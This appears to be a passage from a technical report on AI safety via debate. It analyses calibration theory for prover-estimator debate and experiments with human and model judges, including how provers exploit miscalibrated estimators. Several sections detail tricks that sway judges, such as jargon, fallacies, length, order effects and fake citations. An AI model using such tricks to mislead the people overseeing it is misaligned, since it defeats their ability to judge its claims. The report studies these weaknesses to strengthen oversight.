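*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) contrasts multicalibration with a weaker property, multiaccuracy, which only requires the average prediction in each group to match the average outcome. Suppose an estimator reports 0.3 for half the technical subclaims and 0.7 for the other half, but 50% of each half are true. The estimator is multiaccurate for technical subclaims because its average prediction is correct. But the prover sees each number before choosing a side, so it can say "too low" about every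 0.3 and "too high" about every 0.7, earning an average of 0.2 each time. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires about 70% of the technical subclaims given 0.7 to be true, and only half are.

Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for every imaginable group, since two of those groups are "the subclaims that are true" and "the subclaims that are false". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the groups to those that can be identified from the available data with limited computation. They also show how to turn any predictor into a multicalibrated one without making it less accurate. The number of labeled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, according to *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021).

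*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) judges an estimator by whether tests can distinguish answers drawn from its probabilities from true answers. A tester receives a subclaim and an answer, which is either the true answer or one drawn at random using the estimator's probability. The estimator is outcome indistinguishable, to within ε, if every test in a given class accepts true answers and drawn answers at rates that differ by at most ε. Consider a test that accepts whenever a subclaim is technical and the answer is "false". With the estimator that always reports 0.7, this test accepts 25% of the true answers but only 15% of the drawn ones, so it distinguishes between them (author's own arithmetic).

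Dwork and colleagues also consider a case in which half the outcomes are certain to happen and half are certain not to, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. A predictor that assigns 50% to every outcome is then indistinguishable from the truth, but it would fail immediately against an observer who could separate the two halves. Similarly, in the example of ten subclaims with one hidden flaw, 0.9 is a good enough answer only as long as the prover can't find the flaw.

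The strength of outcome indistinguishability also depends on what the tester is given. It is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy if the tester is given only subclaims and answers, and to multicalibration if the tester is also given the stated probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' tests can use the estimator's stated distribution, so their version corresponds to multicalibration over groups that the prover's strategy can pick out. When testers can also query the predictor on cases they choose, the known methods require far larger predictors.

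To prove that a suitable estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues begin with one that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. They look for a test, built from the prover's strategy, that can distinguish the estimator's answers from the truth. They adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference the test detected, then look for another test. The process must end after a limited number of steps, so the final estimator isn't too large.

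A laboratory can't carry out this procedure, because every step uses the true answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 8^q, which is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The vote over 99 studies may be stable, but the proof's estimator could not handle it in one step.

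### When the debaters adapt

Recalibration would not fix the estimator in the example, which always says 0.7 and is already calibrated. Once the prover learns to choose only technical subclaims, just 50% of the subclaims given 0.7 are true, and recalibrating then would lower the estimate to 0.5. The prover could then switch to plain subclaims, which are true 90% of the time, and gain 0.4 by saying "too low", twice what it could gain before the correction.

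Any single number that replaced 0.7 would still be at least 0.2 away from the truth for one of the two groups (author's own arithmetic). The laboratory could correct each group separately, but only if it noticed the difference that the prover was exploiting.

The same problem arises when a laboratory corrects a judge's reports using ordinary questions, because trained debaters may lead people to different questions, as Irving warns. Collecting judgments on the new questions would help only until the debaters changed their strategy again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent adapted to its current strategy, but people can't retrain a human judge that quickly.

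### A judge's report in the last round

The theorem assumes that the human answer at the last level is correct. Suppose the protocol instead uses a judge's reported probability. The prover then earns the report minus the estimator's probability for saying "too low", and the negative of that for saying "too high". The calculations below are the author's own and use the five judges from the earlier example of 100 claims. They assume that the final subclaims are like those claims, and that the judge's report depends on whether a subclaim is true but not otherwise on what the estimator knows.

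With an error-free judge, a prover that says the estimator's probability is too low earns exactly 1 more on a true subclaim than on a false one, given the same estimate. With a fallible judge, the difference shrinks to the slope, which is the judge's mean report on true subclaims minus its mean report on false ones.

| Judge | Mean report if true | Mean report if false | Slope | Loss to an estimator that correctly says 0.95 |
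|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A (always 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B (calibrated) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| C (overconfident) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| D (underconfident) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| E (labels reversed) | 0.32 | 0.68 | −0.36 | 0.61 |

The last column covers subclaims that are true 95% of the time and an estimator that assigns them a probability of 0.95. With an error-free judge, the prover could gain nothing on average. Under judge A, the prover gains 0.45 every time by saying "too high", even though the estimator was right. This breaks the proof of soundness, because accurate probabilities no longer protect the estimator.

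The proof of completeness also fails with Judge A. If a final subclaim is true and the estimator gives it a probability of 1, the honest prover in the proof says "too low" and loses 0.5. Other strategies can't restore both guarantees, because rewards don't depend on what is true when the judge always says 50%. Any messages that guaranteed a reward for defending a true claim would earn the same reward for a false one.

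Although Judge B is perfectly calibrated, a correct estimator still loses 0.29 under it. B's limited resolution keeps its average report on true subclaims at 0.68, well below 1. The honest prover also loses 0.32 if it says "too low" when the estimator correctly gives a true subclaim a probability of 1, while its guaranteed reward with six levels and a ρ of 2 was only 1/128. The prover's total would stay above zero only if the judge's mean report on true subclaims exceeded 0.992, which is close to the 99% confidence that Barnes and Christiano thought unreasonable.

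The prover could avoid that loss by saying "about right", but the estimator could then report 0.68 for every true subclaim without penalty. With a ρ of 2, an error of 0.32 can grow to 0.64 one level up, and two levels up the estimator can give a true claim a probability of 0.

Removing the probabilities wouldn't make the judge's task much easier. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, with six levels and a ρ of 2, an error-free judge is guaranteed only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, so it takes 293 debates to guarantee a 99% chance of catching it. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of being wrong about each final subclaim, an honest debater would have a 95% chance of losing at least one of those 293 debates.

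A laboratory that knew the judge's two mean reports could correct the payments:

corrected report = (report − mean report if false) / slope

The correction changes judge B's reports of 0.8 to 1.33 and those of 0.2 to −0.33. The corrected values average 1 on true subclaims and 0 on false ones, as an error-free judge's answers do, though they are no longer probabilities. Using C, D or E as the judge gives exactly the same rewards after correction, because those three sort the claims as B does. The correction can't help with A, whose slope is zero. The last round therefore needs a judge who separates true subclaims from false ones, and a laboratory can correct the scale of the reports afterwards.

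The correction works only on average and only while the debaters keep choosing the same kinds of subclaims. Suppose the prover can recognize the false claims to which judge B gives 0.8, and picks one of them. The estimator correctly gives it a probability of zero, and the prover says "too low". With the correction, the prover earns 1.33 from the judge's mistake instead of 0.8.

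## Experiments with human judges

In the worked example of a six-level prover-estimator debate, the honest prover needs a judge whose mean report on true subclaims exceeds 0.992. People who judged whole debates in experiments did much worse, picking the right answer 84% of the time in one experiment and 51.5% in another. Most of these experiments also recorded the judges' confidence, but a confidence rating is not always a probability, which limits what the experiments can show about calibration.

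### Four experiments and their response scales

The nineteen judges in the oldest of the four experiments, by Michael and colleagues, worked under favorable conditions. They could question the debaters and see verified quotations from the story. A bar chart showed them what they would score if either answer were right, and they learned the right answer after every session. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and nobody argues against it.

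Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, spent three rounds with one or two copies of the language model GPT-4o, and then answered again. Two copies debated in 448 sessions, and a single copy acted as an advisor in another 448. The published version also includes claims about climate change, but all the figures here are for COVID-19.

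*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes an experiment with 507 people and ten little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners. About half the judges held a true general belief about their topic (for example, that supersonic airliners once existed), and about half held a false one. Each judge chose between two specific statements before and after a debate or a session with a single advisor. In each debate, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds. Some judges also discussed their answers in groups.

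In the fourth experiment, from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. Two language models accused different suspects, and the judge read the debate and decided which suspect was the culprit. The researchers added a rhetorical trick to one side of most debates.

| Experiment | Judges | How they answered | What the answers can show |
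|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | Divided 100% between two answers | Calibration and resolution |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | True or false, then confidence from 0 to 100 | Resolution, and calibration if the ratings are probabilities |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 507 | One of two statements, then confidence from 0 to 100 | Resolution |
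| Liu and colleagues | 369 | One of two suspects, then confidence on a seven-point scale | Resolution |

### What verdicts alone reveal

Even without confidence ratings, the share of correct verdicts sets a minimum for resolution. Suppose half the claims are true and a share a of the verdicts are right. If we group the claims by verdict, f(1 − f) in each group is the group's accuracy times its error rate. The average of that product over the groups can't exceed the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so

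RES ≥ 0.25 − a(1 − a) = (a − ½)²

If the judge's verdict follows from a stated probability, the probabilities have at least this much resolution, because they divide the claims at least as finely as the verdicts do. Judge B from the earlier example is right 80% of the time and has exactly the minimum resolution, 0.3² or 0.09. The table applies the formula to the four experiments. The calculations are this report's own and assume that half the claims in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were true.

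| Experiment | Protocol | Accuracy | Minimum RES | Share of UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debate between people | 84% | 0.116 | 46% |
| Michael and colleagues | Single human advisor | 74% | 0.058 | 23% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 70.1% | 0.040 | 16% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single advisor | 60.0% | 0.010 | 4% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Debate | 57.6% | 0.006 | 2% |
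| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Single advisor | 48.8% | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Debate | 51.5% | 0.0002 | 0.1% |

The experiments used different questions, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. It does show that judges can become more accurate and still have very little resolution. In the experiment with 507 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The improvement was statistically significant, but much of it only brought the judges up to chance, which was 50%. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right at the end, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least as well about 9% of the time (author's own arithmetic).

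### Probabilities under a scoring rule

Only Michael and colleagues asked for probabilities and rewarded honest ones. They measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they grouped the final judgments into bins ten percentage points wide, took the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more judgments.

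Their published scores also allow a rough check on calibration. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each round. The fifth column below adds that penalty back. The last column gives the score the judges would have received if they had chosen the same answers but always stated a confidence equal to their overall accuracy. Both columns are this report's own calculations.

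| Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE | Score without penalty | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Single human advisor | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| Debate between AI models | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| Single AI advisor | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

A judge who says 50% every time scores −1. After sessions with a single human advisor, judges were right 74% of the time but still scored slightly worse than −1, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Michael and colleagues point out that, once the penalty for length is included, judges in every setting except debates between people would have scored better by saying 50% at the start. Without the penalty, judges with a single AI advisor scored slightly better than −1, but those in debates between AI models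 still did not.

The gap between the last two columns is REL − RES for answer confidence on the logarithmic scale. It is 0.12 for debates between people, about 0.21 for single human advisors, and 0.25 and 0.23 for the two AI settings. REL, the penalty for miscalibration, is therefore at least that large in each setting. Debate was associated with better calibration when people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 debated poorly and often repeated quotations it had already used, so an opponent may improve the judge's calibration only if the opponent argues well.

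ECE differs in the same direction for debates between people, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.17 is uncertain because chance inflates measured miscalibration more in 96 sessions than in 154.

In all four settings, judges who assigned more than 90% probability to one answer were too confident. When judges of debates between people were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Some of that shortfall may come from faulty questions, because the debaters' ratings suggested that even an ideal judge would match the marked answers only about 92.5% of the time. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in debates between people and overconfident with a single human advisor. A correction learned from one protocol would therefore worsen some reports from the other.

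Michael and colleagues also measured calibration over every turn, not just the last one, and found the lowest error in debates between AI models. They attribute this to the many reports between 50% and 60%, a range in which their judges were better calibrated than elsewhere. Judges who often report probabilities in this range resemble judge A, who always says 50%.

### Testing the claim of better calibration

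Rahman and colleagues' judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Their score after single-advisor sessions was 0.335, which is far worse than 0.25. Rahman and colleagues interpret the difference between the two scores as better calibration after debates. Accuracy accounts for only about 0.03 of that difference, as calculated earlier for answer confidence.

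We can redo the calculation for claim probability, where UNC depends on the share of claims that are true (author's own arithmetic).

| Share of claims that are true | UNC | REL − RES, debate | REL − RES, single advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.019 | 0.085 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.24 | −0.009 | 0.095 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.125 |

After debates, the judges did better than someone who always reported the base rate only if that rate was between about 36% and 64%. After single-advisor sessions, they did worse than such a person whatever the base rate. If both protocols used the same mix of claims, UNC was the same for both, and the whole gap of 0.104 between them comes from REL and RES. Accuracy is then not a separate explanation for the gap, because the ability to answer correctly is part of resolution.

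None of this separates REL from RES, but one more assumption separates them well enough to test the claim. If a share a of the answers given with the same confidence are right, the Brier score for that group is its miscalibration plus a(1 − a), a term that changing the stated confidence cannot remove. Across all groups, a(1 − a) averages at most the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, which is 0.210 after debates and 0.240 after single-advisor sessions.

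If at least half the answers are right at every level of confidence, a(1 − a) is never less than half the group's error rate. The second part therefore averages at least 0.150 after debates and 0.200 after single-advisor sessions. Subtracting these limits from the Brier scores gives a range for REL (author's own derivation).

| Protocol | Brier score | Lowest possible REL | Highest possible REL |
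|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.231 | 0.021 | 0.082 |
| Single advisor | 0.335 | 0.095 | 0.135 |

The ranges don't overlap, so if the assumption holds, judges were better calibrated after debates, as Rahman and colleagues said, although the Brier score alone didn't prove it. The assumption might fail if judges were mostly wrong at some level of confidence. The ranges also ignore sampling error, which matters because the same 68 people gave all the answers. Rahman and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could group the judgments by confidence and replace these ranges with estimates.

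The same method puts the resolution of answer confidence between 0 and 0.060 after debates and between 0 and 0.040 after single-advisor sessions, so debate may or may not have helped judges know when they were right.

Calibration was worse with a single advisor, apparently because nobody pointed out the flaws in the argument when the advisor defended a wrong answer. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a single-advisor session, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Those who were wrong both before and after the session also became more confident, by 20.0% with a single advisor and 9.9% with a debate.

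*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also uses the Brier score as its measure of calibration. The accuracy and Brier scores of 21 human judges varied less from person to person in debates than in single-advisor sessions. Because accuracy affects the Brier score, the smaller variation in Brier scores doesn't show that the judges were more similarly calibrated.

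### Ratings that are not probabilities

All these calculations treat a rating of 80 as an 80% chance of being right. On a question with two answers, nobody should then give a rating below 50, because a judge who thought an answer had a 30% chance of being right would choose the other one. Rahman and colleagues' judges nevertheless gave some ratings below 50. Rahman and colleagues report percentages for judges who kept or changed their answers in enough detail to reconstruct how often the first answers, given before any debate or advice, were right (author's reconstruction, combining both protocols).

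| First confidence rating | Sessions | First answer right | Rating read as a percentage | Rating read with 0 as a pure guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 115 | 53% | 0% to 40% | 50% to 70% |
| 40 to 70 | 317 | 56% | 40% to 70% | 70% to 85% |
| 70 to 100 | 464 | 69% | 70% to 100% | 85% to 100% |

When judges gave ratings of 40 or less, they were right slightly more than half the time, so they probably meant "I'm not sure" rather than "I'm probably wrong". If 0 stands for a guess and 100 for certainty, a rating of 20 means a 60% chance of being right and a rating of 90 means 95%.

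These two readings lead to different conclusions about calibration. If the ratings are percentages, those in the lowest band are too low and those in the middle band are about right. If 0 means a guess, the lowest band is roughly right and the middle band is overconfident. The highest band is overconfident under both readings, but much more so under the second.

Resolution (RES) is the same under both readings because it doesn't depend on the labels, as in Yates's example of forecasts made in words or symbols. With these three bands, the RES of answer confidence is 0.005, about 2% of the uncertainty over whether an answer is right. REL does depend on the labels, so it has no definite value until someone assigns a probability to each rating.

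Assigning each rating the accuracy observed at that rating would recalibrate the ratings. REL would then be zero for any judge, however overconfident, so it would no longer measure how well calibrated the judge was.

Misreading the scale may have affected Rahman and colleagues' Brier scores. If 13% of the final answers had ratings averaging 20, and half of those answers were right, the low ratings would add about 0.012 to REL (author's own arithmetic). That is small compared with a Brier score of 0.335, but about equal to the smallest difference in REL between the two protocols that their ranges allow. The evidence for better calibration after debates is therefore weaker if judges gave low ratings more often after single-advisor sessions.

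Both 2026 experiments recorded judges' confidence on scales whose points don't correspond to specific probabilities. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"), and Liu and colleagues used a seven-point scale. A judge who is "extremely confident" and wrong a quarter of the time may be overconfident, but how overconfident depends on what the judge means by "extremely".

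### Opposite findings about confidence

These two experiments can still show whether confident judges are right more often, but their results conflict. In the experiment with 507 people, the researchers pooled the judgments people made after debates, before any group discussion. Overall, 61.3% of the judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence rating of at least 75 and 75.0% of those with a rating of at least 85.

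The last group contained only 27.6% of the judgments. These percentages are consistent with about 217 judgments, where 45 of the 60 most confident were right (75%), as were 88 of the other 157 (56%). Chance alone would rarely produce this difference if the judgments were independent. But splitting the judgments at 85 gives a RES of only 0.007, or 3% of the uncertainty over whether a verdict is right (author's own arithmetic). A laboratory that kept only the confident verdicts would discard nearly three-quarters of its data, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

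Liu and colleagues found no meaningful difference in accuracy between confident and hesitant judges. Of their 369 judges, 107 gave a rating of 6 or 7, and judges at those levels were right less than half the time. If accuracy doesn't change with confidence, the RES of answer confidence is zero, whatever probabilities the ratings stand for. If a 6 or 7 stands for more than a 50% chance of being right, those judges were also poorly calibrated, because they were overconfident.

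The difference in subject matter may explain part of the conflict. The experiment with 507 people was about real technologies, so some judges may have had relevant knowledge and rightly felt confident. Rahman and colleagues' judges also assessed claims about the real world, and their first answers show a similar pattern: 69% were right at ratings of 70 or more, compared with 55% at lower ratings. Liu and colleagues' judges knew only what the debaters told them about a fictional case. Michael and colleagues' judges also dealt with fiction, and in debates between people they were right 84% of the time overall and only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

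Another possible reason is that Liu and colleagues used only four stories. Among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. A story that leads most readers to the wrong suspect will produce many confident mistakes, and one such story among four can hide a link between confidence and accuracy in the others. The experiment with 507 people used 100 pairs of statements, so no single pair could have as much influence. Neither explanation has been tested, and the experiments also differ in their scales, debaters and judges.

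Debate may help judges least when they already think they know the answer. In the experiment with 507 people, judges who started out less confident gained about four percentage points more in accuracy than confident ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. Counts reconstructed from Rahman and colleagues' percentages show a stronger pattern. After debates, accuracy rose by 20 points among judges whose first rating was at most 40, by 11 points in the middle band, and by only 1 point among the most confident (author's own arithmetic). The most confident judges gained little even though 30% of their first answers in those sessions were wrong.

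### How a debater can move the verdict

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric can sway judges by making one side of a debate longer, filling it with professional jargon, building it around a logical fallacy, or having it keep returning to facts from its opening speech. They applied each trick equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and to the other side. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

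Average accuracy does not reveal this effect. It was about 51% in debates without a trick and 52% with one, because the tricks favored the correct answer as often as the wrong one. With a shift of 8.6 points, judges would be right about 60% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit used the trick and about 43% when the other debater did (author's own arithmetic). If only dishonest debaters learned the trick during training, judges would be right less than half the time.

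More confident judges were also slightly more likely to choose the side that used a trick. Each extra point of confidence on the seven-point scale was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing that side, although this result was barely significant. A laboratory that gave more weight to confident verdicts could therefore reward manipulation.

The researchers showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on a model. This selection may imitate training fairly well, since training also favors whatever works on the judge, but the result doesn't show how often debaters would discover such tricks.

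Recognizing a trick may offer some protection. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and judges may have been more willing to see bias in the side they had just rejected. Knowing more about the type of bias beforehand made no difference.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the speaker accusing the real culprit went first and 41% when that speaker went second, which they interpret as an advantage for the first speaker. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. The stories differed so much in difficulty that the two in which the correct accuser went first may have been easier.

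### Whole questions and subclaims

All five experiments scored judges on the debate's main question. None asked people for the probability of a subclaim and compared their answers with the truth. In the last round of a recursive debate, the human estimates the probability of a subclaim, so these experiments don't directly measure the judgment that the protocol depends on.

Small subclaims could be easier to judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges who based their decision on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. In a story about a stolen necklace, the figures were 85% and 25%. This suggests that people judge better when a debate directs them to something concrete, which a debate that ends in one small factual question is supposed to do. The support for this is weak, though, because judges mostly cited physical evidence in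 the two easier stories, and in the easiest one those who cited it did slightly worse than the rest.

Judges could still make other mistakes, however small the question is. Michael and colleagues examined the debates between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A smaller question gives the judge less to overlook, but in a recursive debate one such mistake decides the whole argument.

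## Tests of AI models as judges

Researchers can collect far more verdicts from model judges than from people. Rahman and colleagues' experiment with people had 896 sessions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports tests in which a thousand model verdicts cost between $0.02 and $7.31. With so many verdicts, chance has much less effect on estimates of calibration and resolution.

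But more verdicts help only if they cover more questions. The models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave over 75,000 verdicts, all about the same 100 pairs of statements. Results for models also may not apply to people. In that study, people who started with a false belief about the topic were right more often after a debate, while copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief were right slightly less often.

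### Confidence and accuracy before and after a debate

Like the study's human judges, the models chose between two statements and rated their confidence before and after reading a debate. The table shows the results for five models that had no instructions about what to believe. The last column is this report's own calculation, which treats the ratings as percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after | Mean confidence before and after | Confidence minus accuracy, after |
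|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 86.0 → 84.7 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 87.2 → 87.1 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.5 → 89.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 96.1 → 96.9 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 94.6 → 95.4 | +4.1 |

Accuracy changed by up to six points, but mean confidence changed by at most 1.4 points. Claude became more overconfident after the debate even though its confidence fell, because its accuracy fell further. GPT-5.2 became underconfident because its accuracy rose while its confidence did not. Each row covers fewer than 200 verdicts, and only GPT-5.2's change in accuracy was statistically significant. The last column understates miscalibration if a judge is too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others.

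The facts were probably in these models' training data, which would explain why the models were right so often before the debate. The researchers therefore also tested copies prompted with a true or a false belief, as in their jury experiments. Claude's results were as follows.

| Belief in the instructions | Protocol | Accuracy before and after | Mean confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
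| True | Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| False | Debate | 13.1% → 8.1% | 82.8 → 79.9 |
| True | Single advisor | 92.0% → 75.0% | 86.6 → 80.1 |
| False | Single advisor | 11.0% → 21.0% | 82.8 → 77.3 |

Confidence fell in all four rows, although accuracy rose in two and fell in two. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern more strongly. With a false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while its confidence fell from 94.3 to 87.8. A laboratory therefore couldn't tell from a drop in a model's confidence whether the debate had helped or misled it. People's confidence, by contrast, rose after both protocols.

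The model judges' confidence depended more on the belief given in their instructions than on whether the answer was right. In panels of judges, before any discussion, confidence was about 10 points higher when an answer agreed with the instructed belief, but only 3.5 points higher when it was correct. The AUC, which here measures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, was between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges given a true belief and between 0.10 and 0.37 for those given a false one.

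*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes the first group's confidence as apparently "calibrated", but the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't measure calibration. By the table's figures, Claude was underconfident by about 11 points after a debate when its belief was true and overconfident by about 72 points when its belief was false.

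Both versions of Claude nevertheless had high resolution for claim probability. Based on their verdicts alone, RES was at least 0.19 with the true belief and 0.18 with the false one, out of a possible 0.25 (author's own arithmetic). Like judge E's reports, the verdicts of the copy with the false belief are informative once reversed. But a laboratory would need to know which belief was false to reverse them, and if it knew that, it would hardly need the judge. If it couldn't tell the copies apart, the verdicts it saw would be right 51% of the time, and most of the information would cancel out.

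Smaller models had the additional weakness of favoring whichever argument came first. Without instructions about what to believe, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models chose the first argument about 70% of the time (author's own arithmetic). Gemma's mean confidence was at least 93.5 in every condition, so its ratings did not reveal this preference. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such preference.

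### When the more confident debater wins

Models can also use confidence to choose an answer without a separate judge. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either LLaMA-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each model gave an answer, its reasons and a confidence score, which was either a number the model wrote or one calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer. Over two rounds, the models read each other's answers and revised their own. If they still disagreed, the system chose the answer with the higher confidence score.

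Lin and Hooi tried several ways of calibrating these scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores on other questions with known answers, then uses the curve to convert new scores into probabilities. It raised accuracy in 12 of 16 comparisons with uncorrected scores, by up to 5.3 percentage points. It lowered accuracy in three, by less than one point each time, and made no difference in one. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of similar scores, lowered accuracy in 11 of the 16 comparisons (author's own counts).

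To explain such differences, Lin and Hooi used a measure they call the win rate. It is the percentage of questions on which the correct model was more confident, counting only questions where the two models disagreed and had different confidence scores. The win rate measures discrimination rather than calibration. If the correct model's confidence were always 30% and the incorrect model's always 20%, the win rate would be 100%, but neither score would match how often answers with that score were right.

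The table gives three of their results for confidence calculated from word probabilities. Each cell shows the figure without correction and then with Platt scaling. The win rates are for the models' first answers, before they had read each other's, and the calibration errors (ECE) are for their final answers.

| Partner of GPT-4o-mini | Questions | ECE | Win rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
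| Phi-4 | Arithmetic (BIGGSM) | 0.315 → 0.068 | 22% → 82% | 69.4% → 74.7% |
| Phi-4 | General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.182 → 0.010 | 61% → 67% | 80.1% → 83.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.391 → 0.045 | 82% → 82% | 71.9% → 71.1% |

On the competition problems, Platt scaling removed nearly 90% of the calibration error, but it didn't make the correct model more likely to be the more confident one, and accuracy didn't improve. On the arithmetic questions, Platt scaling reversed which model usually had the higher score, and accuracy rose by five points.

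Correcting each model's calibration separately can improve their joint decision, even though it adds no information to either model's estimates. Suppose one model gives 95% confidence when it is right 60% of the time, and the other gives 80% when it is right 75% of the time. When they disagree, the joint decision follows the less reliable model before correction and the more reliable one after. This is consistent with the rule that recalibration can't add resolution, because that rule applies to one judge's reports, and here each model has its own correction.

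When GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 stated their confidence in words on the competition problems, Platt scaling raised the win rate from 42% to 77%, but accuracy stayed at 78.4%. Lin and Hooi suggest this may be because the win rate leaves out tied scores. The models also read each other's scores during the discussion, so correcting the scores could change their arguments as well as the final choice. These debaters were working together to find the right answer, so they lacked the incentive to exaggerate that a reward for winning creates.

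### Good calibration and exploitable errors

Lukassen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a calibrated judge is hard to fool. They tested seven ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The judges decided which of two responses to a question was better, and did not read debates.

The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score and the ECE, using 972 unaltered prompts. They then changed each prompt in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict, for example by adding a fake citation or a sentence claiming that most people prefer the worse response. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even on an identical prompt, so the researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the alteration. They call the difference the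 excess.

Two of the typed models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are useful to compare because both are built on the same language model, Qwen3.8-27B. The first three rows of the table are for 439 unaltered prompts on everyday topics. The other rows give the excess per 100 verdicts.

| Measure | Perplexity Decider | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.21 |
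| Emotional tone added to either response | 29 | 29 |
| Fake citation added to the better response | 38 | 34 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse response | 26 | 27 |
| Order of the responses swapped | 8 | 14 |

Perplexity Decider is much better calibrated than Clef, but three of the four changes affect the two models about equally. The better response came first half the time, so UNC is 0.25, and both models have a RES of at least about 0.07 (author's own derivation from the Brier scores and ECEs). They may therefore sort the responses about equally well, with Clef giving less accurate probabilities. Across all eight typed models, Lukassen and colleagues found that better calibration wasn't associated with less bias.

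Jev, another typed model, chose the better response to mathematics and science questions almost every time, with an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.01. After GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, Jev chose it 73 percentage points less often. Jev's good calibration on the original responses therefore does not guarantee good calibration in a debate, where debaters can write in a different style.

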